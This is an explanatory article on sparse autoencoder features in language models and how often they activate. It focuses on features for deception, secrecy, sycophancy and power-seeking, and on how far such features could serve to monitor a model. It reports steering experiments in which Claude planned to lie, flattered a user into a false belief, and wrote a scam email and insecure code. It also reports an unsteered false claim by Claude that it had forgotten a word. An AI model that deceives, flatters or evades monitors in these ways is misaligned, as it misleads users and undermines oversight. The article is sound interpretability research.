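# Safety-relevant features found by sparse autoencoders and how often they activate

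## What is a feature, and what does it mean for one to activate?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to split that activity into a very large number of separate parts, called features. One feature may respond to text in Arabic script, another to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and another to mistakes in program code. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported features that respond to deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and described them as potentially relevant to safety.

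These features are of interest partly because they might help engineers monitor models. If a model has a feature for deception, an engineer could in principle watch that feature while the model works. How far this could go depends on how often such features activate, on what text, and whether an inactive feature means that the concept is absent. Templeton and colleagues cautioned against reading much into the mere existence of these features, since a model can have a feature for lying without ever lying.

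### Tokens, activity and directions

Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token has its own list of numbers, which changes from layer to layer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes this list as a shared channel, usually called the residual stream, that the components of each layer read from and add their output to. The model's activity at a given layer and token is the list of numbers at that point. A feature activates or does not activate on each token separately.

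The individual numbers are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small model in which a single unit responded to Korean text, academic citations, web requests and English dialogue. Most work on sparse autoencoders therefore starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern across the whole list of numbers. The further the activity extends along the "French" direction, the more strongly the model represents the text as French. When several concepts apply at once, their patterns add up.

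A list of 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably has to keep track of far more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) sets out the idea that networks get round this limit by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. This can work because most concepts are absent from most text. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest possible case, where a single number stores two concepts, the first as +1 and the second as −1. A positive number means the first concept is present, a negative number means the second is, and zero means neither is. The scheme fails only when both concepts occur together, because they cancel to zero. If each occurs independently on 1% of tokens, that happens on one token in 10,000, and the readout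 still captures about 99% of the variation in each concept. The readout has to treat positive and negative values separately, because a purely linear readout of the same number never captures more than half of the variation, however rare the concepts are.

It is less clear how well this describes real language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks, with a warning that it was very unclear what would generalise. Shi and colleagues point to reports that models represent days and months in a circle, which does not obviously fit one direction per concept, though the interpretation is contested. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models in some fundamental sense consist of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact, and a sparse autoencoder will return a set of directions in either case.

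### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

Write *x* for the activity on one token, a list of *D* numbers. The full set of features that one autoencoder learns is its dictionary, and its size is *F*, usually much larger than *D*. In the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely, *D* was 512 and *F* was 4,096. The formulas below follow Templeton and colleagues, with lighter notation. First, an encoder computes a strength for each feature *i*:

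$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a list of *D* weights, the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up the results", and $b_i$ is a single number. The sum $w_i \cdot x$ measures how much of a certain pattern the activity contains. If $b_i$ is negative, it acts as a threshold that this sum has to exceed. The max, called a ReLU, turns negative results into zero. Saying that a feature is active, "activates" or "fires" on a token means only that $f_i(x)$ is above zero.

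Next, a decoder tries to rebuild the activity from the strengths alone:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The list $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activity, $d_i$ is the direction of feature *i* (again *D* numbers), and *c* is a fixed offset of the same length. The reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, is the part of the activity that the decoder fails to rebuild, and it can be sizeable. For instance, the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, which leaves up to 35% unexplained.

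Training adjusts all the weights, offsets and directions so as to lower one quantity, the loss:

$$L = \operatorname{average}\left[\; \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert \;\right]$$

The average runs over the tokens of the training text. The first term is the squared length of the error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up each feature's strength times the length of its direction, $\lVert d_i \rVert$, and multiplies the sum by $\lambda$, a number the researcher picks beforehand. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, training could shrink the penalty by pairing tiny strengths with very long directions. An accurate copy takes many active features, but the penalty is lowest when none are active, so training has to balance the two terms, and no one specifies what a feature should mean.

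The penalty grows with the strength of a feature's activation, so it also weakens features that should be active. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by replacing the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the *k* largest encoder outputs on each token and sets the rest to zero.

A feature is a unit of the sparse autoencoder's dictionary, while a concept is what a person would say the text is about. The two may match well, badly or in part. Shi and colleagues prefer to call the units "latents", because it is an open question whether they match anything the model itself uses. "Feature" is the more common word, but calling a unit a feature doesn't guarantee such a match either.

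### An example with two numbers and three features

In a toy example, a model's activity is two numbers, and the dictionary has three features whose directions point 120 degrees apart. Small networks do learn this triangular arrangement. The three directions stand for French, lying and computer code. The encoder weights equal the directions, every $b_i$ is −0.2, *c* is zero and $\lambda$ is 0.4.

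Now suppose a token comes from a French text with a slight suggestion of lying. The model's activity contains 2 units of the French direction and 0.4 units of the lying direction, which add up to *x* = (1.80, 0.35).

| Feature | Direction | Direction · *x* | After adding −0.2 | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1.80 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Lying | (−0.50, 0.87) | −0.60 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Code | (−0.50, −0.87) | −1.20 | −1.40 | 0 |

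Only the French feature activates. The decoder returns (1.60, 0), which leaves an error of (0.20, 0.35) with a squared length of 0.16. The penalty is 0.4 × 1.60 = 0.64, so the loss on this token is 0.80.

The lying feature stayed off even though lying was part of the activity. The two directions point partly away from each other, so the strong French component pushes the score for lying below zero. A better encoder would not turn the feature on, because the loss is lower with it off. Strengths of 2 for French and 0.4 for lying would rebuild the activity perfectly, but the penalty would bring the loss to 0.96, compared with 0.80 when the lying feature is off. The penalty also weakens the French feature. Raising its strength to 1.80 would cut the squared error to 0.12 but increase the loss to 0.84.

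The trace of lying is still in the model. It makes up the whole second number of the error, so anyone who looks only at active features will miss it. The feature still works in other cases, since one unit of lying on its own would activate it at a strength of 0.8. This example uses numbers chosen to produce the problem. Real models have far more dimensions, so their directions can lie much closer to right angles and the crowding should be milder.

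### How strongly, how often, and how common

A feature has a strength on each token. Its firing rate in a body of text is the share of tokens on which that strength is above zero. Bricken and colleagues call this rate feature density. Neither measure is the same as the frequency of the concept in the text, which one could count without any model.

The activations of the Arabic-script feature in Bricken and colleagues' small model are easy to check, because software can recognise Arabic characters with near certainty. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was only 25% where the feature was barely active, and 98% where its activation strength was above 5. A firing rate counts weak and strong activations equally.

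The feature also did not activate on several instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", the definite article, where a second Arabic feature activated instead. Larger dictionaries often divide a concept among narrower features in this way. Researchers call this feature splitting.

A little arithmetic ties these quantities together. Let *p* be the share of tokens that belong to the concept, *s* the share of those tokens on which the feature activates, and *q* the share of the feature's active tokens that really belong to the concept. Then

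$$\text{firing rate} = \frac{p \times s}{q}$$

With *p* at 0.13% and *q* at 81%, the Arabic feature would have a firing rate of 0.16% if it caught every Arabic token and 0.08% if it caught half of them. So we cannot tell from a low firing rate alone whether the concept is rare or the feature misses much of a common one.

A firing rate that sounds very low can be ordinary. The firing rates of all the features in a dictionary add up to the average number of features active per token. For Claude 3 Sonnet that average was below 300, so in the smallest of its dictionaries, which has about a million features, the mean firing rate is under 0.03%.

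A feature is called dead if it never activates in the test sample, and live if it does. Which features count as dead depends on the size of the sample. Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both call a feature dead if it doesn't activate over 10 million tokens, while Bricken and colleagues used 100 million examples and found that 168 of their 4,096 features were dead. A feature that activates at random on one token in ten million has a 37% chance of not activating in the 10-million-token test, so some features labeled dead may just be very rare. But many features are dead because of how the autoencoder was trained. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead when they did nothing to prevent it, and 7% were dead in a dictionary of 16 million features when they did.

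### Labels, steering and probes

Because nobody can read through millions of features by hand, researchers give a language model some of the texts that activate a feature and have it write a short description, called an automated label. To test a label, Bricken and colleagues gave Claude only the description and had it predict how strongly the feature would activate on tokens it had not seen. Templeton and colleagues checked four features with simple meanings more directly, by having Claude 3 Opus grade how well the text fitted the description for roughly a thousand activations of each feature. The text fitted very well where activations were strongest, and tended to be about related subjects where they were weaker.

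Such grades measure whether the concept is present when the feature is active. For monitoring, it matters at least as much whether the feature is active when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure, partly because it is difficult to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way. Labels can also be too broad without anyone noticing. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the much broader label "stop" still scored highly. If the label "deception" were too broad in the same way, a reader would expect the feature to activate much more widely than it does.

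Steering tests how a feature affects the model's output by forcing the feature to a chosen strength while the model runs. When Templeton and colleagues forced the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet claimed to be the bridge. When they forced the feature for code errors high, the model responded to correct code with an invented error message. This is good evidence that a direction can influence behaviour. However, as Zhao notes, steering may bypass the computation that would normally switch the feature on, and it can push the activity into states that never arise in ordinary use. Steering therefore doesn't show how often a feature activates by itself.

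A linear probe starts from the concept instead. The researcher collects labeled examples, such as honest and deceptive statements, and trains a simple classifier that computes one weighted sum of the activity and labels a statement deceptive when the sum passes a threshold. In the toy example, a probe that puts its weight on the second number would detect the faint lying that the feature missed, as long as no code was present to cancel it. A successful probe shows only that the information can be read from the activity. Shi and colleagues point out that even networks with random weights make many properties of their input linearly readable, so the model may not use what the probe finds. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, as the case of two concepts in one number shows.

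Researchers can also use probes to check what a dictionary contains. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or identifying a language. For each task, they fitted a probe to each feature and kept the best one. A good score means that one feature tracks the concept closely, but if the score is poor, the concept may still be spread across several features or left in the reconstruction error.

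## Which safety-relevant features have been reported, and how were they found?

The claim that a large commercial model, Claude, has features for deception, secrecy and sycophancy comes from a study that Templeton and colleagues published on 21 May 2024. Bricken and colleagues had earlier used sparse autoencoders on a small model, but it was not known whether the method would work on a large one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the extraction of features from models with billions of parameters to mid-2024, citing the Claude study.

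### Three dictionaries for one layer

Templeton and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, in the version customers were using at the time. They recorded the residual stream halfway through the model. Training a sparse autoencoder there takes less compute than training one on the larger layers inside the model, and the researchers expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features. A feature spread over several earlier layers can also appear as one direction in the residual stream, because the outputs of those layers add up. Features that depend partly on later layers remain hard to interpret.

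The researchers trained three dictionaries on this layer, with 1,048,576 (1M), 4,194,304 (4M) and 33,554,432 (34M) features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, and explained variance was at least 65%.

The dictionaries' training text resembled part of Claude's pretraining data. It contained no images and no conversations in the format that Claude uses with its users. So although Claude was already a finished assistant, any features the dictionaries contain about flattery or lying come from how it processes ordinary documents, not from its conversations with users.

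### The texts that activate them

The table lists the best-known features connected with deception and power, with some of the texts that activate each one most strongly.

| Feature | Dictionary | Some of its strongest texts |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic praise | 1M | A toast to the "most popular Emperor Nero"; a servant telling his master that his wisdom is beyond question |
| Secrecy or discreetness | 1M | Talk of a "black-ops response"; a remark that someone could have donated to a synagogue under a pseudonym |
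| Internal conflict | 1M | A man who finds himself "in a terrible quandary" |
| Treacherous turns | 34M | A company buyer who pulls a bait-and-switch; a platform that brings in advertising once it dominates; a prosecutor who goes back on a promise after a confession |
| Biding time, hiding strength | 34M | Someone who keeps quiet for nearly ten years; someone waiting for the perfect moment for revenge |
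| Influence and manipulation | 34M | Advice on staying on the boss's radar; a plan to get back on the Bureau Chief's good side |
| Self-improving AI | 34M | Comments about an AI that can reprogram itself |

Nearly all of these texts are about people. Many read like film or television subtitles, with short lines of dialogue about revenge or secret missions. Others read like comments under news stories. A related feature for sarcastic praise activates on a jibe that someone's talent is wasted "here at hn", presumably the technology forum Hacker News. The feature for self-improving AI is the only one in the table that is about AI.

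Such features shouldn't be very surprising in a dictionary trained on ordinary text because, as Templeton and colleagues remark, Claude's training data surely includes countless stories about betrayal, yes-men and killer robots.

Some features have names that are more dramatic than the texts they activate on, so the names need to be read with some care. In AI safety, a "treacherous turn" is when an AI that cooperated while it was weak turns on people once it is strong enough. The feature with that name activates on texts about corporate buyers and prosecutors. An appendix to the study describes the same feature as people exposing their true goals after a triggering event, which fits the texts better. Similarly, the main text presents another feature as related to the production of biological weapons, while the appendix describes it as discussion of the threat of biological weapons.

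A feature learned from stories about people might also activate when an AI does something similar. Templeton and colleagues found some encouraging signs of such generalisation. A feature for unsafe code activates on actual security flaws, on abstract discussion of them, and on photographs of people bypassing security measures. A feature for software backdoors activates on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive, even though the sparse autoencoders were trained on text alone. The researchers hope that if the training text includes abstract discussion of a danger, the features will also activate on specific cases of it, but they call these observations very preliminary. Direct tests are still needed to show whether the deception features activate when a model itself deceives.

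The published examples can't show whether the praise feature also activates when Claude flatters a user. For each feature, Templeton and colleagues show a few of the 20 inputs that activated it most strongly in The Pile and Common Crawl, two public collections of text that don't include the conversations on which Anthropic trained Claude as an assistant. The examples also tend to be blunt, because they are chosen for strong activation. The researchers note that for some features connected with bias, the texts with the strongest activations are racist screeds, while weaker activations can correspond to more subtle discrimination.

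### Ninety more features

Besides the features for unsafe code and backdoors, the study reports many others that it counts as safety-relevant, including features for scam emails, racist slurs, terrorism and awareness of gender bias in professions. The appendix lists 90 features under eleven headings. The two largest groups have 14 features each. One covers bias and misinformation, and the other covers weapons of mass destruction and catastrophic risks. Eleven features concern dangers of AI, ten concern deception and social manipulation, and seven concern power-seeking.

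The descriptions are short, and Claude wrote most of them. Some fit their heading well, such as "betrayal, double-crossing, and friends turning on each other" under power-seeking. Others fit less well. Of the ten features under deception, one activates on text that expresses an opinion or takes a stance on a topic, which is probably common online, and another activates on expressions of empathy. None of the ten descriptions mentions an AI. Under dangers of AI, one feature is for the computer game *Universal Paperclips* and activates strongly on tokens related to paperclips.

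Templeton and colleagues call a feature "safety-relevant" if it has a plausible connection to some way AI could do harm, so the category is loose. A list of only the features for an AI deceiving its own users would be much shorter.

### How the researchers searched

The researchers searched for features related to particular subjects, mainly by giving the model a prompt about the subject and looking at which features activated most strongly on a chosen token. Automated labels let them quickly see what each feature was likely to be about.

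A single prompt often activates features for its wording. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the strongest feature was for the Golden Gate Bridge, but the next was for the word "bridge" in several languages, and others were for phrases containing "Golden Gate" and for names of bridges. Similarly, a prompt about a lying politician might activate features for politics, quotation marks and the word "lie".

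To filter these out, the researchers used sets of prompts. They kept only the features that activated on every prompt about the subject, and often removed those that also activated on a contrasting prompt. In some cases Claude wrote the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good. For the unsafe-code feature, they also trained a linear classifier on the feature strengths for a small collection of safe and vulnerable programs, to see which features distinguished the two.

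Another way to find features is to start from a known one and look at its neighbours, the features whose directions are most similar to its own. For example, the neighbours of the feature for internal conflict include features for balancing trade-offs, for opposing principles, and for reluctance and guilt.

All of these methods find features that match a subject. To find features that affect what the model writes next, the researchers used attribution. Before it picks a next token, a language model gives every possible token a score. Take the difference between the score of one token, $\ell_A$, and the score of an alternative, $\ell_B$. The attribution of feature *i* is

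$$a_i = f_i(x)\; \left( d_i \cdot \nabla_x (\ell_A - \ell_B) \right)$$

where $f_i(x)$ and $d_i$ are the feature's strength and direction, as before, and the gradient $\nabla_x$ gives the change in the score difference for a small change in each number of the activity. The result estimates how far the feature pushes the model towards A and away from B.

The researchers applied attribution to a request for instructions on making methamphetamine, at the point where Claude had written "I" and was about to write "cannot". The feature with the highest attribution for "cannot" was a general harm feature, which activates on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. So this feature seems to help Claude refuse. A monitor that flagged every activation of it would raise an alarm while the model was behaving as intended.

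Attribution matters because the most active features are often not the ones that most affect the output. On two test prompts, Templeton and colleagues found that the effect of switching a feature off had a correlation of about 0.81 with the feature's attribution, but only 0.12 with its strength. In one of the prompts, Claude had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and the feature for California was among the five most important for the answer but only the 97th strongest. A search for the strongest features on a prompt about deception could therefore easily miss the features that matter most. Both test prompts were simple, however, and the researchers describe the basketball one as somewhat cherry-picked.

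### A list of finds

The researchers listed only features that they looked for and found, so we can't tell from their list how many safety-relevant features the dictionaries contain or what share of all features is safety-relevant. They also don't report how many candidates they rejected or which subjects they searched for without success.

The appendix lists 90 features, but it omits those for sycophantic praise, secrecy, internal conflict, and influence and manipulation, which are among the most prominent in the main text. Several entries are also hard to tell apart. One is about "biological weapons, viruses, and bioweapons", a second about biological weapons, bioterrorism and biological warfare agents, a third about the threat of biological weapons, and a fourth about terrorists' use of biological and chemical weapons. These features may respond to different texts, but a dictionary that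 split the subject less finely would have given a shorter list that covered the same ground.

To estimate how many features concern deception or another chosen subject, someone would need to check a random sample. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 of the model's individual units, but only to see which were easier to interpret. A sample of 100 would also be nearly useless for counting rare subjects. If one feature in 10,000 concerned deception, the sample would have about a 1% chance of including one. This is a good practical reason to search for specific subjects, but because the search was targeted, dividing 90 by the number of features in the dictionaries gives a figure with no clear meaning.

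A subject's absence from the list is also weak evidence that Claude 3 Sonnet has no feature for it. The researchers think it quite likely that they are orders of magnitude short of finding all the model's features, so a missing subject may be one that nobody searched for or that these dictionaries failed to pick up.

### Forcing the features on

For many of the features it reports, the study also gives a steering experiment. The method changes as little of the activity as possible. It splits the activity into the part that the dictionary rebuilds and the reconstruction error, sets one feature to a chosen strength *v* in the rebuilt part, and adds the error back unchanged. The activity *x* becomes

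$$x' = x + (v - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

so the only change is a shift along the direction of feature *i*. The researchers apply it at every token.

The researchers usually had to set *v* well above the feature's maximum activation in the training text to get interesting results. They suspect this is because related features normally activate together, so one feature alone has to be much stronger to have the same effect. Most experiments used values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, Claude typically produced nonsense, such as repeating one token endlessly.

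With the secrecy feature set to 5 times its maximum activation, Claude planned to lie to the user and keep a secret. It wrote this plan in a scratchpad, where it reasons before answering.

In the sycophantic-praise experiment, which also set the feature to 5 times its maximum activation, a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Claude normally replied that the saying is well known and that people have used it since at least the 1800s. With the feature forced on, Claude agreed that the saying was new, called it brilliant, and told the user that they were an unmatched genius. The feature made Claude endorse a false claim as well as flatter the user, and the false claim matters more for safety.

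Amplifying other features had similar effects. With the scam-email feature set to 10 times its maximum, Claude wrote a message asking for a million dollars, which it had refused to do before. With the unsafe-code feature at 5 times its maximum, it wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw. With a feature for hatred and slurs at 20 times its maximum, it alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. The researchers found this unnerving, but they point out that Claude wouldn't necessarily say such things in normal operation, because the experiment forces it into behaviour it was trained to resist.

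One experiment started from a false statement that Claude made without any steering. The researchers asked it to forget a word, and Claude claimed it had, although a model of this type can't forget a word that is still in the text it processes. They found a feature for internal conflict among those active just before Claude's final response. When they forced this feature to twice its maximum at that point, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't really forget. Forcing a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

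This experiment is the most interesting one for detecting deception, because a feature became active on its own while the model was about to say something untrue. The feature the researchers noticed was one for internal conflict, which activates most strongly on texts about people torn between two choices. They say they might not have predicted it, and present this as an advantage of a dictionary over a probe, which has to be trained for a concept chosen in advance. It is also a problem for monitoring, because someone watching only the features labelled "deception" would have missed this one. The experiment used a single prompt, chosen because it reliably produced an untruthful answer, so it doesn't show how often the internal-conflict feature also activates before a true answer.

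### Would a few examples have done as well?

All of this might be possible without a dictionary of millions of features. A simpler way to steer a model is to take a prompt that contains the concept and one that doesn't, record the model's activity on the last token of each, and subtract one from the other. The difference is a steering vector, a direction that researchers can add to the model's activity in any amount. They call it a few-shot vector when it comes from a few examples.

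Templeton and colleagues compared steering with features to steering with few-shot vectors for seven concepts. For secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine, they could usefully steer the model with the feature but not with the vector. For gender bias and agreement, the two worked about equally well. They also looked at the texts on which the few-shot vectors were strongest, but could not interpret the vectors in any of the cases they tried.

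The result favours features, but the comparison was biased towards them. The researchers chose the seven cases because steering with the feature had already worked, so the vector could at best match it. They made each vector from only one or two examples of each kind, adjusted its strength by hand and judged the outputs by eye. They acknowledge that with more examples, methods that don't use features may work as well or better. For a company that wants to watch for one known behaviour and can collect a few hundred examples of it, this experiment gives little reason to prefer a dictionary.

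### Knowing about lies and lying

Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into these features, and distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. The texts that activate a feature are evidence that the model knows about lies. Steering is evidence about whether it can lie, although setting a feature to 5 times its normal maximum may make the model do things it would never do otherwise. Finding out whether it actually lies requires observing the features while the model acts without steering, and the example of the forgotten word is the closest the study comes to this. The researchers write that their work doesn't show that any of the features are useful for safety, only that many seem plausibly useful.

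Another of their experiments shows how easy it is to misinterpret these features. They asked Claude four harmless questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?" and "What's going on in your head?", and excluded features that also activated when someone asked about the weather. The strongest remaining features included ones for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, ghosts and spirits, being trapped or confined, and people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it.

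Templeton and colleagues warn against concluding that Claude secretly resents its situation. They suggest that the model may use a feature for harmful AI when it explains that its training made it harmless. Stories about robots are a large part of what people have written about artificial minds, so it isn't surprising that asking an AI about its feelings activates features for such stories. This means that a monitor can detect a feature with an alarming label during an innocent conversation.

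### GPT-4 and GPT-2

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) presented a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues trained it on 40 billion tokens, using activity recorded five-sixths of the way through the model, whereas Anthropic had used the halfway point. The features they describe include some that activate on the same concept in several languages and some for technical subjects such as algebraic rings. OpenAI also published a public viewer for looking up features and the texts that activate them.

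Gao and colleagues set out to show that one can find safety-relevant features quickly. They used GPT-2 small, a far smaller and older model, with a dictionary of 131,072 features. They wrote a prompt, picked some next tokens that would show the behaviour and some that wouldn't, and ranked the features by strength times gradient, similar to the attribution method above. They soon found features for profanity and for sexual content about children. Forcing the profanity feature to negative values made the model swear much less, although it still sometimes copied swear words from the prompt.

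This shows that a dictionary an eighth the size of Anthropic's smallest can contain safety-relevant features. It is weaker evidence about deception. A feature can recognise profanity from a token or two because profanity consists of particular words, but a model needs a good deal of context to recognise deception, which depends on what the speaker knows and what came before.

The GPT-4 dictionary is not ideal for this purpose either. Gao and colleagues trained it on passages of only 64 tokens, roughly two or three sentences, which they say may be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. A conversation in which a model learns a fact, decides to hide it and then gives a false answer will usually be longer. Gao and colleagues also report that many features, especially in GPT-4, have no single clear meaning when random activations are examined and not just the strongest ones.

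## How often do these features activate, and how is that measured?

Researchers run the model over a large body of text, apply the sparse autoencoder to each token, and count the tokens that activate a given feature. The searches described above don't show how often a feature activates, because a prompt about betrayal can turn up a betrayal feature whether that feature activates on one token in a thousand or one in a million.

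### Counting activations

For a sample of *N* tokens with activity $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the firing rate of feature *i* is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f_i(x_t) > \epsilon\right]$$

The bracket is 1 if the feature's strength on token *t* is above the threshold $\epsilon$, and 0 otherwise. Bricken and colleagues use a threshold of zero. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses one millionth, which should give nearly the same count.

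The choice of tokens to sample matters more. The steering study measures activation only on the last token of each of 2,048 passages from Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so the lowest rate it can record above zero is 1 in 2,048. A feature that activates on one token in 39,000 would get a rate of zero about 95% of the time. The study also filters out features that activate almost never or almost always before selecting 300 for its experiments. That is sensible for a study of steering, but a set of features chosen this way will contain few rare ones.

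### The same feature in different text

A feature's firing rate depends on the text used to measure it. Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up features of open models, uses different text for different dictionaries. For one dictionary of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, it uses 36,864 passages of 128 tokens from The Pile, or about 4.7 million tokens. For a GPT-2 small dictionary, it uses 24,576 passages of the same length from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, or about 3.1 million tokens. A feature labelled "lying" may therefore have a higher rate in one dictionary than in the other just because the two samples contain different kinds of writing.

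A feature's measured activation rate could depend heavily on the text used to measure it. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for dialogue and the idea of an assistant that activates on a wide variety of prompts in the format Claude uses with its users. The sparse autoencoders' training text didn't include that format, so the feature's rate in the training text would be a poor guide to how often it activates when people talk to Claude.

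Passage length can also change a feature's measured activation rate. Some features activate strongly on the marker that opens a text. If a feature activated only on that marker, and the count included it, the feature's rate would be 0.8% in passages of 128 tokens and 0.1% in passages of 1,024 tokens.

### Whether weak activations count

When a feature activates weakly, the text often doesn't match its label. Only a quarter of the tokens that barely activated the Arabic-script feature were Arabic. Templeton and colleagues found that a Claude 3 Sonnet feature for transport infrastructure, such as trains, tunnels and bridges, also activates weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

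The researchers don't expect very weak activations to mean much. They observed that rounding weak activations down to zero can make features more specific without adding much reconstruction error. This would also lower the firing rates, perhaps by a lot, because weak activations tend to far outnumber strong ones. But a higher threshold isn't always better for safety purposes, because subtle cases of a concept may activate a feature only weakly.

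Some dictionaries already have a built-in cut-off. The top-k rule, for instance, removes many weak activations, and Gao and colleagues found evidence that dictionaries with this rule have fewer spurious activations than those with a ReLU. Under the top-k rule, whether a feature counts as active also depends on the other features. The same encoder output may count as active on a token where few other features have high outputs, but not on one where many do. Activation rates from top-k and ReLU dictionaries therefore aren't directly comparable.

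The examples on a feature's page can also make strong activations look more common than they are. Besides the strongest examples, Templeton and colleagues show random ones from equal-width ranges of activation strength between zero and the maximum. This helps readers see how a feature's meaning changes with strength, but it gives rare strong activations as much space as common weak ones.

### Histograms from a one-layer model

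The most detailed early account of firing rates comes from Bricken and colleagues, who trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a one-layer model. For each dictionary, they plotted a histogram of the features' firing rates on a logarithmic scale, because the rates typically ranged from 1 in 1,000 tokens to 1 in a million.

Many of the histograms had two peaks. In the example the researchers discuss, these were at activation rates of about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. They call the features around the first peak the "high density cluster", although even these activate rarely, and suspect that this peak may really be two, with the other at about 1 in 1,000. Almost all the features in this cluster were interpretable, compared with almost none in the "ultralow density cluster" around 1 in 10 million. The ultralow density cluster seemed to be an artifact of training the autoencoder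 rather than a real property of the model. The researchers describe the evidence on interpretability as anecdotal.

In this small model, a rate of 1 in 100,000 was normal for a meaningful feature, while 1 in 10 million was suspicious. The same cut-off would be wrong for Claude, which presumably represents many more rare concepts. Even in the small model, the two clusters often overlapped in dictionaries with many features and a strong sparsity penalty, so the researchers separated them by also looking at each feature's encoder threshold and how closely its encoder weights matched its direction.

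Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, replicated the main results on another one-layer model, and Bricken and colleagues published his comments with their study. He found no dead features, but more than half of the features were in an ultra-low-frequency cluster, which in his replication meant rates below 1 in 10,000. Almost all of these had nearly the same encoder weights, and on one input 95% of them activated at once. He couldn't interpret the direction they shared. This is evidence against treating rarity as a sign of a precise meaning, because thousands of these rare features may have been copies of one detector.

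As Bricken and colleagues made their dictionaries larger, they found not only more features but also rarer ones. Some of that is unavoidable arithmetic.

### The average rate

The firing rates in a dictionary add up to *L*, the average number of features active per token, because over *N* tokens there are *N* × *L* activations and feature *i* accounts for $N r_i$ of them. Dead features contribute nothing to this sum, which gives

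$$\text{mean firing rate of live features} = \frac{L}{\text{number of live features}}$$

For the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries *L* was below 300, and Templeton and colleagues report that about 2%, 35% and 65% of the features were dead. This is enough to put a ceiling on the mean rate of each dictionary:

| Dictionary | Live features | Highest possible mean rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1.03 million | 1 token in 3,400 |
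| 4M | 2.73 million | 1 token in 9,100 |
| 34M | 11.7 million | 1 token in 39,000 |

If about the same number of features activate per token in each dictionary, the average live feature in the largest dictionary must activate about 11 times less often than in the smallest, even with the same model and text. The feature for secrecy comes from the 1M dictionary and the one for treacherous turns from the 34M dictionary, so a lower rate for treacherous turns would not show that the model represents them less often than secrecy.

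A few very frequent features can also pull the average far above the rate of a typical feature. Templeton and colleagues speculate that Zipf's law, under which the *n*th most common item is about 1/*n* as common as the first, may be at work in their dictionaries. If the rates in the 1M dictionary followed this pattern, with 300 features active per token and no rate above 100%, the median feature would activate on about 1 token in 20,000, and more than 90% of the live features would activate less often than the average. In the 34M dictionary, the median would be about 1 in 280,000. The true distribution may be different, but it is unlikely that most features activate at close to the average rate.

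### Ordinary features and very frequent ones

In small dictionaries, ordinary features activate far more often than this. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates for a dictionary of 4,096 features with 64 active per token, so on average a feature activates on 1.6% of tokens. Features whose activations overlapped little with those of any feature in a reference dictionary had median rates of 0.8% to 1.0%, while those with a close match had medians of 2.5% or more. The Gemma dictionary mentioned above has 16,384 features and about 124 active per token, so its mean is about 0.8%, at least 25 times the mean for Claude's 1M dictionary.

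Features stop being sparse when too many are active at once in too small a dictionary. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features and 512 active per token, so the average feature was active on 25% of tokens. Many of the features activated extremely often. These were easy to describe, but only because a description that covers nearly everything is right most of the time.

Even in dictionaries that are sparse on average, researchers often find features that activate on 10% to 50% of tokens. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They could find and steer features, but they also saw unusual activation behaviour, and they ask whether automated labels might hide it.

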